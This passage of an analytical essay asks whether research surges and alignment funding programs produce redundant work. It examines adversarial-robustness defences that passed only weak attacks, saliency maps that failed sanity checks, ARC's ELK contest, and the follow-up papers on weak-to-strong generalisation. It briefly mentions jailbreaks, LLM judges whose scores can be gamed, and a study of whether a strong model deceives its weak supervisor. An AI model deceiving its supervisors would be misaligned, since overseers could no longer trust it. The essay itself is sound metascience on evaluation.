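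Shared authorship may help explain this. Danchev and colleagues found that two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9 percent of the time if they shared an author and 88.9 percent if they did not. Researchers may be slower to notice or report errors in results they have already published, or they may repeat an error because they use the same methods. Independence of methods predicted replication about as strongly as independence of authors. But when Danchev and colleagues put all their measures into one model, centralisation and the number of supporting papers largely accounted for both effects.

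This is probably the most useful biomedical result for judging a surge, because it partly supports both sides. As the defenders say, more papers on a claim make it more trustworthy, but only if they come from people who work independently of one another. A funding program that gives a hundred newcomers the same few mentors and the same software may produce a hundred papers that provide far fewer than a hundred independent checks.

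The comparison with AI has limits. Danchev and colleagues only observed existing communities, so an unmeasured difference between centralised and decentralised topics could account for some of the gap. Work on language models also differs from work on cells because anyone with the code and the model can rerun an experiment exactly. This makes mistakes easier to catch, but a mistake in shared code will give everyone who uses it the same wrong answer.

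### What racing does to quality

Having many independent teams also creates a problem, because they compete. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this competition in structural biology, where scientists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The database records objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could judge quality without relying on citations or referees.

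In their model, a scientist who keeps working on a protein's structure improves it but risks another team publishing first. Important proteins attract more teams, so the risk is greatest for them and scientists stop refining their structures earliest. As the model predicts, proteins that looked more promising in advance drew more competition, and teams finished their structures faster and at lower quality. This relationship was weaker for scientists at structural genomics centres, whose jobs depend less on publishing first. If the whole explanation were that important proteins are harder to work on, the relationship should have been just as strong at those centres.

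This supports the worry that racing teams cut corners, and it suggests that the damage is worst on the questions a field cares about most. Interpretability researchers have no measure of quality as objective as the fit of a protein structure. The closest equivalent of a rushed structure would be an SAE paper without a strong baseline, and readers may not recognise that it was rushed.

*Scooped!* (2025), a related paper by the same economists, compares teams that worked on the same protein at the same time. The teams that lost the race were only slightly less likely to publish than the winners, and their papers received about a fifth fewer citations. Models in which the first team takes all the credit therefore exaggerate the penalty for coming second, at least in this field. Scientists who know they will get most of the credit even if they come second have less reason to hurry or to avoid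 a crowded topic.

### Thresholds for fields and for groups

Evidence for critical mass is harder to find, because it requires observing a field before and after it reaches the threshold. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Luís Bettencourt, David Kaiser and Jasleen Kaur (2009) traced co-authorship from the beginnings of eight fields, including superstring theory, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. At first, researchers formed small, separate clusters. As a field developed, chains of co-authors connected most of them into one large cluster. This happened in every field except cold fusion, which most physicists regard as a failure.

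In the simplest mathematical model of a network, where links form at random, a cluster of this kind appears once people have more than one collaborator on average. Forty researchers who often collaborated across laboratories could easily form one, while a thousand who worked in isolated pairs never would. If critical mass means reaching this threshold, a funder might reach it more cheaply by paying for visits and joint projects than by recruiting.

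However, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur chose their fields with hindsight and included only one clear failure. Success may also lead researchers to connect, since people want to collaborate in a field that is going well. Too much connection can be harmful, as the results on drugs and genes suggest, although a network can be connected without a few people appearing on most of the papers.

Ralph Kenna and Bertrand Berche (2011) put actual numbers on critical mass in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, but for research groups. They used the grades that expert panels gave to British university research in 2008. Their model assumes that a group's strength comes from its members and from the exchanges between them. In a simplified form, N people produce

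S = aN + bN²

where a is what a person contributes alone and b measures the benefit of exchanges. Quality per head is then a + bN, which rises with the size of the group. At some size N_c people can no longer talk to all their colleagues, the group splits into smaller circles, and quality per head levels off at about a + bN_c.

One more person adds about a + 2bN to a small group and a + bN_c to a large one. These gains are equal when N is half of N_c, a size called the lower critical mass. A funder gets the most from one extra post by giving it to the large group if the small group is below the lower critical mass, and to the small group if it is between the lower critical mass and N_c. Kenna and Berche put the two thresholds at about 13 and 25 people in physics, and about 2 and 4 in pure mathematics. But good departments may attract more staff, and panels may favour famous departments. Either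 effect would make size look more useful than it is.

These numbers are very weak evidence of how many people a whole field needs. The model depends on colleagues talking to each other, and N_c exists because a person can only keep up so many conversations. Researchers in a field share results mostly through papers, code and trained models, which thousands of strangers can use without speaking to the people who made them. A field may need a minimum number of people to build those tools, but the grades of British departments don't measure that.

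Critical-mass thresholds for research groups at most suggest a minimum number of people for independent checking. Two physics groups at the lower critical mass would have 26 people in total, and each could test the other's claims. Defenders of research surges who cite these thresholds are therefore citing evidence for fairly small teams, and a field could assign such teams to several different directions.

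Other evidence comes from studies of how long fields and ideas last. *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution* (Chavalarias and Cointet, 2013) reconstructed the lineages of scientific fields from digital libraries and found that a field's density, roughly how cohesive it is, was clearly correlated with its short-term survival. *Anatomy of Scientific Evolution* (Yun, Kim and Jeong, 2015) searched English texts from 1800 to 2008 and found that scientific concepts whose early adoption passed a threshold, even slightly, could last much longer.

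That resembles critical mass, but an idea can survive without producing good results. In the model that Yun and colleagues built to explain their data, concepts that became common slowly tended to have more innate strength than concepts that became common fast. A burst of early enthusiasm may carry a fairly weak idea over the threshold, after which it survives because people already use it.

### How much money it takes to move a scientist

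All of this assumes that funders can start a surge. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers tested how far money changes what scientists work on. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, runs open competitions but also issues calls for applications on specific topics. Myers compared the topics of these calls with scientists' previous work to estimate how quickly interest falls as a call moves away from a scientist's usual subject, and how much extra money would make up for the distance.

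Even a small change in scientists' research direction required a substantial amount of expected funding. But the targeted funding calls also attracted more productive scientists, and Myers thought this might more than offset the extra cost of targeting.

Because changing research topics is hard, many applicants to a funding call will be people who were already close to the topic and would have done something similar anyway. The growth that follows a call therefore looks bigger than the change in what people study. A surge made up of such people wastes less, because they give up less other work to join it, but it also achieves less. Scientists who have spent years learning a method will not leave it for a small grant elsewhere, so a funder who sends people in the wrong direction may have to pay again to redirect them.

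The NIH estimates probably exaggerate these costs for much of alignment research. Myers studied scientists who mostly had laboratories, staff and a specialty already. A recent graduate on a three-month fellowship has none of these and could move into or out of a research area much more easily. Senior researchers who have spent years on one technique are more like the scientists Myers studied. So a funding program can probably create a surge of beginners cheaply, but the senior researchers who can best judge whether the direction is any good are the most expensive to move.

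*Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* notes that research on funding has focused on its effects on individual scientists, and that the best ways to grow a new field remain unclear.

### Counting interpretability papers

For AI itself, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts the papers on each topic in each year from 2017 to 2025. It covers 80,814 papers from the main tracks of five leading conferences (ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A program extracted keywords from the titles and author-supplied keywords, and merged different spellings of the same term.

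They found 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The count grew by a factor of 3.7 from 2024 to 2025, partly because the conferences accepted more papers overall (19,800, up from 14,399). Mechanistic interpretability's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.19 to 0.51 percent, a factor of about 2.7.

| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
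| Reasoning | 47 | 216 | 4.6× |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 22 | 97 | 4.4× |
| Flow matching | 30 | 118 | 3.9× |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 27 | 100 | 3.7× |
| All topics | 14,399 | 19,800 | 1.4× |

The other topics in the table are unrelated to alignment funding. Retrieval-augmented generation lets a language model look things up in a collection of documents, and flow matching is a way to train models that generate images and other data. They grew at least as fast as mechanistic interpretability, so fast growth alone is not a sign that a funding program caused a surge. Papers on diffusion models, which also generate images, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025, so a topic with a hundred papers is small by the standards of AI.

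Khanbayov and Kurban expect mechanistic interpretability to reach perhaps 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. They base this forecast partly on an early-warning test, which flags topics that are recent, growing fast, present at several conferences and still fairly small. When they tried the test on data from 2022, only 19 of the 71 topics it flagged went on to at least triple by 2025, though this was twice the rate for all topics. Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on many separate devices, was growing fast in 2022 and then levelled off. Rapid early growth is therefore a poor reason for a newcomer to expect a field to keep growing.

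The count also misses a lot of alignment research because it leaves out workshops, where young topics often appear first, and blog posts, including the one in which Google DeepMind's team announced its retreat from SAEs. The mechanistic interpretability label depends on a paper's keywords, so it can miss papers about SAEs and include papers that have nothing to do with them. Four of the five conferences had closed submissions for 2025 before the March announcement, so most of that year's papers can't show whether anyone changed direction because of it.

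Even a perfect count would not measure redundancy. To measure it, someone would have to read the hundred papers and record which claims each one tests, whether another team had already tested them, and whether the two teams shared authors, models or code. That would be tedious but possible, since Danchev and colleagues did something similar for more than three thousand papers. They could also use the robots' experiments to check which claims were right. Interpretability's closest equivalent to that outside check is a downstream task with a strong baseline.

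## Two earlier surges: adversarial robustness and saliency maps

Two older surges in machine learning began around 2013 and ran for years before anyone properly checked their main results. In the first, researchers tried to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier. In the second, they tried to show which parts of an image a classifier had relied on. Neither surge began with an alignment funding program, but both are old enough that later papers can show which claims held up and whether researchers changed their habits.

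### Why a weak test makes a defence look good

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has spent years testing defences against such inputs, described one to alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A model recognised a photograph of a cat with 88 percent confidence. After changes that people could hardly see, it was 99 percent confident that it showed guacamole. Carlini admitted that this is not a real threat, but he thought it pointed to something fundamental about how these models fail.

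Adversarial robustness research tries to prevent such failures. Let f(x) be the model's answer for image x, y the correct label and ε the largest change allowed. The model is robust on that image if

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which this holds. Nobody can try every altered image, so researchers search for one that fools the model and count the original image as safe if the search fails. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. If a weak search fools it on 10 of those and a thorough search on 85, its measured robust accuracy would be 80 percent with the weak search and 5 percent with the thorough one.

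Researchers who propose a defence usually run this test themselves, and the less effort they put into it, the better their defence looks. Researchers who choose the baseline for their own SAE are in much the same position.

### From a thousand papers to thirteen thousand

Carlini also kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples. Carlini's (2018) reading guide for newcomers, last updated in November 2019, put the length of the list at more than 1,000 papers. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, and a group at the university now continues it.

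Other counts are similar in size. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) searched 612,495 papers from the previous ten years and found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, of which 1,652 might concern defences. Software sorted the papers, so both numbers include some false matches.

It is less clear how many of these people worked on defences and how many on attacks. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) covers more than 400 papers published over three years in six leading conferences and journals. About 74 percent of those at machine learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40 percent at computer vision venues. But *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted studies cited in reviews of AI security and found more attack papers than defence papers from about 2016 onwards, with the widest gap in 2021. Attack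 papers don't necessarily test defences, since many attack ordinary models.

In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced GARD, a program to fund defences and better ways of testing them. *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2019), published in August of that year, put the number of papers proposing defences at several hundred, so GARD joined a surge that was well under way.

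### What happened when outsiders tested the defences

The ICLR 2018 conference accepted 13 papers on defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine whose defences were said to work even against an attacker who knows everything about the model, but came with no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on making inputs that fool the model harder for the standard search to find, without eliminating them. With better searches, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The remaining accuracy was between 0 and 9 percent for the six and 55 percent for the other, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

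Their paper came out in February 2018, before the conference met. It won a best paper award at the ICML conference, according to the blog post *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018). The field noticed the failure quickly and rewarded the people who found it. The next year, Carlini and many collaborators published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which gives guidelines for testing defences.

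In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then tested whether any of this had helped. They picked thirteen defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences to illustrate different ideas, and reported on all thirteen whatever the outcome. By then researchers tested nearly all new defences with attacks designed for that defence, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. All thirteen still did substantially worse than their creators had claimed, and most were no better than having no defence. Because the sample was chosen for variety, the result doesn't mean that every published defence fails, but reviewers at the best conferences had approved all thirteen papers.

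The defences also failed in familiar ways. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that they often just made adversarial examples harder to find, as in 2018, even though their papers argued at length that this was not the case. The negative result had changed what researchers wrote and which tests they ran, but they still did not try hard enough to break their own methods.

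Carlini blamed this partly on incentives. Journals and conferences rarely accept negative results, so someone who has spent six months building a defence gains nothing by breaking it. The award-winning 2018 paper was a different case because it broke seven defences built by other people.

The size of the surge also made reviewing harder. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each received between 50 and 100 defence papers when few reviewers knew how to check one. Suppose each paper has a 5 percent chance of getting no qualified reviewer. The chance that at least one paper goes unchecked is then 40 percent with ten submissions and 98 percent with 75. On average, about four of the 75 would go unchecked. The real problem is probably worse, since newcomers start writing papers before they become good reviewers.

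### A few people did most of the checking

In robustness, there is little sign that the crowd as a whole was checking itself, although defenders of surges say that a crowd exposes failures. Three people did the checking in 2018 and four in 2020, and Carlini and Tramèr's group of four needed only two months. *AutoAdvExBench* cites five papers that together showed over thirty published defences were ineffective, and Carlini wrote or co-wrote four of them. Thirty is about 2 percent of the 1,652 possible defence papers. Other people tested defences as well.

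Danchev and colleagues found that biomedical claims were less reliable when a few people wrote most of the papers on them, so relying this much on Carlini is a reasonable worry. But it hardly matters who tested the individual defences, because anyone can check whether an image fools a model. Tramèr and colleagues also released their code, and the creators of twelve of the thirteen defences accepted the results, while those of the other never replied. The worry applies more to broad verdicts on the field, which are a matter of judgment.

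The crowd still contributed something, because one broken defence shows only that one idea failed, whereas thirteen different ones suggest that the problem itself is very hard. Researchers could learn this only because many people tried many ideas, but they needed thirteen defences, or perhaps a hundred, not 1,652.

### A shared score, and then a plateau

In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined several strong attacks into AutoAttack, a publicly available standard suite that the course notes *Adversarial attacks and defenses* describe as a reliable way to expose overly optimistic claims. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy against AutoAttack, so researchers can no longer rank highly by testing against a weak attack. A fixed suite can still overrate a new defence, though. Tramèr and colleagues had found that no single strategy would have defeated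 all thirteen defences, and concluded that researchers have to adapt the test to each one.

In his talk to alignment researchers, Carlini showed the best results over time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They rose roughly linearly until 2020, and at that rate would have reached about 90 percent by the time of the talk, but they did not improve considerably over the next four years. The list of papers grew several times over in the same period. Many of those papers addressed problems other than raising this score, but the plateau is still good evidence of diminishing returns. It also suggests that the shared score helped researchers reject bad ideas more than it helped them find good ones.

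Bad defences also persisted. Carlini demonstrated one published that year at a top security conference. A one-character change to the test code lowered its accuracy under attack to 5 percent.

Some of the work was useful. Carlini (2022), in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, complained that the field kept publishing defences that undergraduates could break, but said that people who try hard now know how to evaluate a defence correctly. He was most surprised by the success of certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the model's answer. His slides then compare six years of work on robust networks with a single diffusion model, and imply that the diffusion model did better. If so, part of the progress came from a tool that other people had built to generate images, which is some evidence against the view that a hard problem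 mainly needs more people working on it directly.

Much of the field has since moved on to language models. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this has made things worse. It says that even the "toy" problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that the new problems are harder to define, solve and measure. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so researchers often ask another language model to judge. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can then get an almost perfect score without being effective. Carlini said in his talk that he could tell within two days whether an image defence works, but he didn't think anyone could do that for a language model.

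Rando and colleagues also respond to some researchers who say that the problems look harder because the field is finally working on real security, and that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but answer that the worst case has barely improved. Their title is therefore stronger than their argument, at least for anyone who also cares about the average case. Carlini and Tramèr are co-authors, so the paper does not independently confirm their earlier work.

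A few alignment researchers treated the record as a reason to work elsewhere. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* describes robustness as an area that has received a lot of attention but made only modest progress, and argues for fault-tolerant alignment, which is much more neglected. Critics would like people to respond to a crowded field this way, but the continued growth of Carlini's list suggests that few researchers did.

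### Explanations that did not depend on the model

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for a model's prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient to show how much the model's score for a label such as "bird" would change with a small change to each pixel. Researchers developed many variants from 2013 onwards, often because the maps looked clearer or more sensible.

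In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test of whether a saliency map has anything to do with the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, until every layer was random. After each step they made a new map and compared it with the original. If a method explains what the model has learned, its map should change a great deal.

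A second test used a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. This network did no better than guessing on new images, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and GradCAM, a method that produces coarser maps, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

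Some other methods gave mixed results, especially those that multiply the gradient by the input. For example, an image might have four pixels with values 0, 0, 5 and 4, and a model might have gradients of 2, −1, 3 and −2. The products are 0, 0, 15 and −8. With random gradients of −1, 4, −2 and 3, the products are 0, 0, −10 and 12. The signs change, but both maps highlight the last two pixels because the first two are black, and their zero values make the products zero. Someone looking at the strength of the highlighting could easily mistake the random model's map for an explanation.

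This test came about five years after the surge began and almost four years after guided backpropagation, although anyone with a trained network could have replaced its weights with random numbers in 2014. Some partial warnings came between 2016 and 2018, when several groups reported that some saliency methods were fragile or insensitive to the model, and Nie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about guided backpropagation through theoretical analysis. But there was no simple test that everyone could run. Researchers later applied the same idea to SAEs by training them on models with random weights.

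Again only a few people found the main failure, though they were not outsiders. Been Kim, one of the six who wrote *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had earlier co-written SmoothGrad, one of the methods tested. The team also used other people's open-source versions of the methods and a widely shared pre-trained network. This is some of the best evidence here for critical mass, because many people had built the shared tools that made the check easy to run, though the evidence would be stronger if the check had come sooner.

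### The test became routine

The surge continued after Adebayo and colleagues published their negative result. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explainable AI, found steady growth in papers from 2016, with especially large jumps at NeurIPS in 2018 and 2020. The number of papers that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one rose substantially in 2019 and again in 2020. This timing is consistent with the negative result making researchers more careful, but a maturing field might have produced more such papers anyway.

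The evidence that the test caught on is clearer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to models that locate objects, and the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) includes it among the standard ways to evaluate a method. Researchers now run it on new methods they develop, as in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

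But passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model, not that it is right. A method that turned the model's weights into random-looking noise would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* takes a good result as a sign that its maps highlight what the model sees, but the test can't support that conclusion. Robustness research had the same problem when people copied the recommended tests without making them strong enough.

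The negative result was also less final than it seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the task. The researchers built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so they knew what a good map should highlight. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed, as did the plain gradient. So a few people with a better test can also overstate a failure, and in this case other researchers only showed this three years later.

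### Can a surge leave a field worse off?

Zach Furman, who writes about interpretability, has argued that such surges can amount to negative progress. He names saliency maps, the study of single neurons and SAEs as ideas that attracted much hype and then stalled when later work undermined them. In his view, researchers then spend their time refuting false results instead of building on true ones.

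His explanation is that carelessness does little harm in most of machine learning. If someone has a bad idea for recognising images, it will score low on a public benchmark and people will drop it. Interpretability has no benchmark for whether anyone has understood a network, but its researchers have kept machine learning's habit of working fast. Furman compares this with a study that applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a simple computer chip and got plausible explanations that completely missed how the chip worked. He concedes that he is perhaps being a bit harsh and that SAEs might still hold some promise.

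Saliency maps fit this account well. People judged them by eye, and some of the maps that looked convincing had little to do with the model. Other people also started to rely on them. Adebayo and colleagues mention a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images that used guided backpropagation, one of the methods that failed their tests. Research can do more harm than redundant work if it produces a method that misleads its users.

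Robustness is harder for Furman's argument to explain, because the field had scores from the beginning. Everyone could report accuracy on the same images with the same limit on changes, and bad ideas still lasted for years. Ordinary accuracy comes out the same whoever measures it, but measured robustness depends on how hard someone searches for changes that fool the model. So a field needs a score that researchers can't raise by making less effort, and Furman's argument survives if it requires that rather than just a public number. AutoAttack came closer to meeting this stricter condition, and false progress became easier to spot.

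Building defences took far more time than refuting them, though. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in at most eight person-months, with four people working for two months. If each defence took one person six months to build, which is the time Carlini mentions, the thirteen together took 78 person-months, about ten times as long as the checking. Most of the loss in robustness research was therefore time spent building things that did not work, which could have gone to other research.

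One proposed remedy is to test interpretability methods on networks whose workings researchers already know. Furman likes the idea but notes that researchers can't be sure what a normally trained network has learned, and that a network forced to learn a particular procedure may not resemble a real model. A method that works on such a network might still fail on the models people care about.

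## What alignment funding programs have been followed by

The surges in research on robustness and saliency maps began without alignment funders. But since 2022, several organisations have offered money for alignment research in directions they chose in advance. The figures in the table come from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC); OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*; *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder; and *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

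| Program | Money | Directions named | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's prizes, 2022 | $274,000 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, December 2023 | $10 million offered | Weak-to-strong generalisation, interpretability, scalable oversight and others | Apparently no public list |
| Open Philanthropy's call, 2025 | About $40 million planned | 21 research areas | Apparently no public count |
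| UK AISI's Alignment Project, launched July 2025 | £27 million | Two broad questions about preventing harmful actions by AI | 60 |

OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million, so its $10 million could have paid for anywhere from five to a hundred projects. It does not seem to have published a report on their results. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, does not seem to have published one for its 2025 call either, although it described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. For an earlier call worth $15.7 million, Open Philanthropy did list recipients by research direction. Without such a list, outsiders can't easily trace which papers a program paid for, let alone judge whether they were redundant.

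### A cheap contest with a quick test

ARC's contest addressed one problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a model to report honestly what it knows. For example, a model guarding a vault might work out that a thief has taped a photograph over the camera. People who see only the camera image would believe the vault is safe, so in training they would reward the model for agreeing. ARC wanted a training method that produces honest answers even in the worst case. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC admitted that for every method it had thought of, it could describe a case in which the model would give a plainly bad answer despite knowing better.

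A proposal meant to work in the worst case fails if there is even one such case, so ARC could judge entries by thinking about them, without running experiments. It received 197 proposals in about two months and awarded money for 56 of them. The 32 main prizes averaged about $7,800. Even if many entries repeated one another, the duplication probably took each entrant days or weeks, whereas a duplicated fellowship project takes months.

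A comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* offers slight evidence that entrants built on one another's ideas. In it, a prize winner estimated that the winning idea would have been half as likely without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and suggested giving Viteri 25 percent of the prize money. The winner based this figure on the Shapley value, a rule in game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which people could join. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first and half the value if the winner is already there, so its average contribution is a quarter.

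ARC later released a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, which it called an open problem central to its approach to ELK. It is unclear whether any contest entry led to that paper. The prize totals show how many ideas ARC found worth paying for, but not whether ELK came any closer to being solved.

### How a weaker model can teach a stronger one

Weak-to-strong generalisation came first on OpenAI's list of directions, and OpenAI published a paper on it the same month. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) starts from the concern that people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. It studied this problem with existing models: a small model stood in for the human supervisors and a large one for the superhuman system.

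They trained the small model on a task and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. They then trained the large model, the student, on these flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for how well the student could have done. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

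If the supervisor is right 70 percent of the time, the student reaches 80 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied every mistake would stay at 70 percent and have a PGR of zero. The student can do better because it already learned a great deal in pre-training, its initial training on huge amounts of text. The supervisor's labels may only need to point it to a task it can nearly do already. Some of the supervisor's mistakes may also have no pattern the student could learn. The researchers examined both possibilities to find out whether the effect would last in future models.

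When GPT-4 was the student and its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, the student typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, according to the summary in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024). Adding a term to the training loss that encourages the student to trust its own answers helped on most of the 22 tasks.

Like the SAE loss, PGR gives newcomers a number they can improve without making real progress. In the example above, a carelessly trained ceiling model that reached only 85 percent would raise the PGR from 0.5 to 0.67, even though the student would be no better. A paper that reports a high PGR therefore needs a well-trained ceiling model. The measure is also unstable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. If they score 88 and 90 percent, an error of half a point in the student's score changes the PGR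 by 0.25.

### Sorting the follow-ups

Researchers were still working on weak-to-strong generalization in May 2026, when *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* appeared. It cites at least 16 earlier papers with "weak-to-strong" in the title. Those titles allow only a rough sorting into checks, extensions and near-duplicates, but that is still more useful than a total count.

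Three of the 16 look like checks. One examines spurious correlations, misleading patterns in the data that a model may learn instead of the task. Another examines distribution shifts, where the test examples differ from the training examples. The third examines the limitations of what its authors call refinement methods. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), a separate paper, belongs with these because it examines whether a strong model might deceive its weak supervisor, which a high PGR on the tested examples would not rule out.

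Among the extensions, *Vision Superalignment* applies the set-up to image models instead of language models, *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* to reasoning, and *Generalizing Trust* to trustworthiness. An extension can also serve as a check, since an effect that appears in image models too is less likely to be a quirk of OpenAI's language tasks.

Near-duplicates are harder to identify. One paper on the list combines weak-to-strong training with scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI). Another combines it with debate, which is a form of scalable oversight, so the two may overlap. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) proposes a contrastive method, as did an earlier paper on a technique named MACPO. The newer paper cites the older one, so its researchers knew about it. The two methods may differ, because "contrastive" covers many different techniques.

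Theory may be the most crowded part. An early result, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, applies when researchers measure error as a squared difference. After training, the student still disagrees with the supervisor's labels to some extent, and the average squared disagreement is the misfit. Under idealised conditions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the student's misfit to the supervisor's labels is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The student does better because it doesn't fully copy its supervisor. The proof assumes that the student can represent the correct answer and any blend of two functions it can represent. Training then finds the representable function nearest to the labels, which must be closer to the truth than the labels are.

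One later paper extends the relation beyond squared error. Another compares two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) covers a family of measures that includes both versions. Moving beyond squared error was worthwhile because language models usually train on a different loss. Each further loss function probably adds less, so the critics' complaint about slight variations seems most plausible here. But a narrower result can look redundant once a general one appears, even though the general one might have taken longer without it.

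A few of the follow-up papers may be near-duplicates, but none has been proven to be. Citation counts would not help much, because papers in a crowded area are cited by their own near-duplicates.

It is also hard to say how much the studies have built on one another. The f-divergence paper cites several of the earlier theoretical results, as one would expect if they had. But *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, published a year after OpenAI's study, described that study as very preliminary, with much left to explore. Another survey of superalignment appeared in the same month, so even the surveys may have overlapped.

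### Programs that spread researchers out

OpenAI singled out three directions and mentioned a handful of others. Open Philanthropy divided its 2025 call into 21 areas, starred eight as favourites and marked three for which it would set a high bar. For research on how models represent concepts, it wanted applicants to diversify beyond SAEs, which it described as the most widely studied approach. It issued the call shortly before Google DeepMind announced its retreat from SAEs. At least one major funder was therefore trying to move researchers away from a popular approach while the number working on it was still growing, which is nearly the opposite of what critics accuse funders of doing.

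Critics can also cite the same call, because Open Philanthropy admitted that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. New moonshots for aligning superintelligence were among the three areas with a high bar, while jailbreaks (inputs that make a model break its developer's rules) had a star. An applicant with an unusual idea therefore faced a harder test than one proposing another jailbreak experiment.

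Very few people made these choices. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a grantmaker on the technical safety team wrote that the team had made $40 million in grants the previous year and would make over $140 million that year, with only three grant investigators. Those totals include grants made outside the 2025 call. A colleague commented that without this grantmaker the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those areas less well. If that's right, a single hire can shift the balance between research directions. Another commenter complained that most of the organisation's grantmakers lack a technical grasp of the hard parts of alignment, so the organisation mostly passes over work on them.

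The British Alignment Project drew on a wider range of fields. UK AISI wanted research on how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and on how to design systems that do not attempt them. It invited people who had never considered the subject. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris received funding to study rules and incentives for AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict. Researchers at LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, are building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. These three projects are unlikely to duplicate one another's work.

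The 60 projects, averaging about £450,000 each, risk being isolated from one another, and if critical mass is real, all of them could fall short of it. They may not get another chance at similar funding soon. When UK AISI announced the awards, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, while promising other academic grants. The funded projects are too new to judge by their results.

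Coefficient Giving has become less reliant on open calls. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by one of its staff, it had not received good applications to fill some important gaps. It now puts more effort into choosing a gap, recruiting a founder and helping set up an organisation, although this takes far more staff time per dollar. Offering money for a neglected topic may not be enough to move people to it, as Myers's NIH results would suggest.

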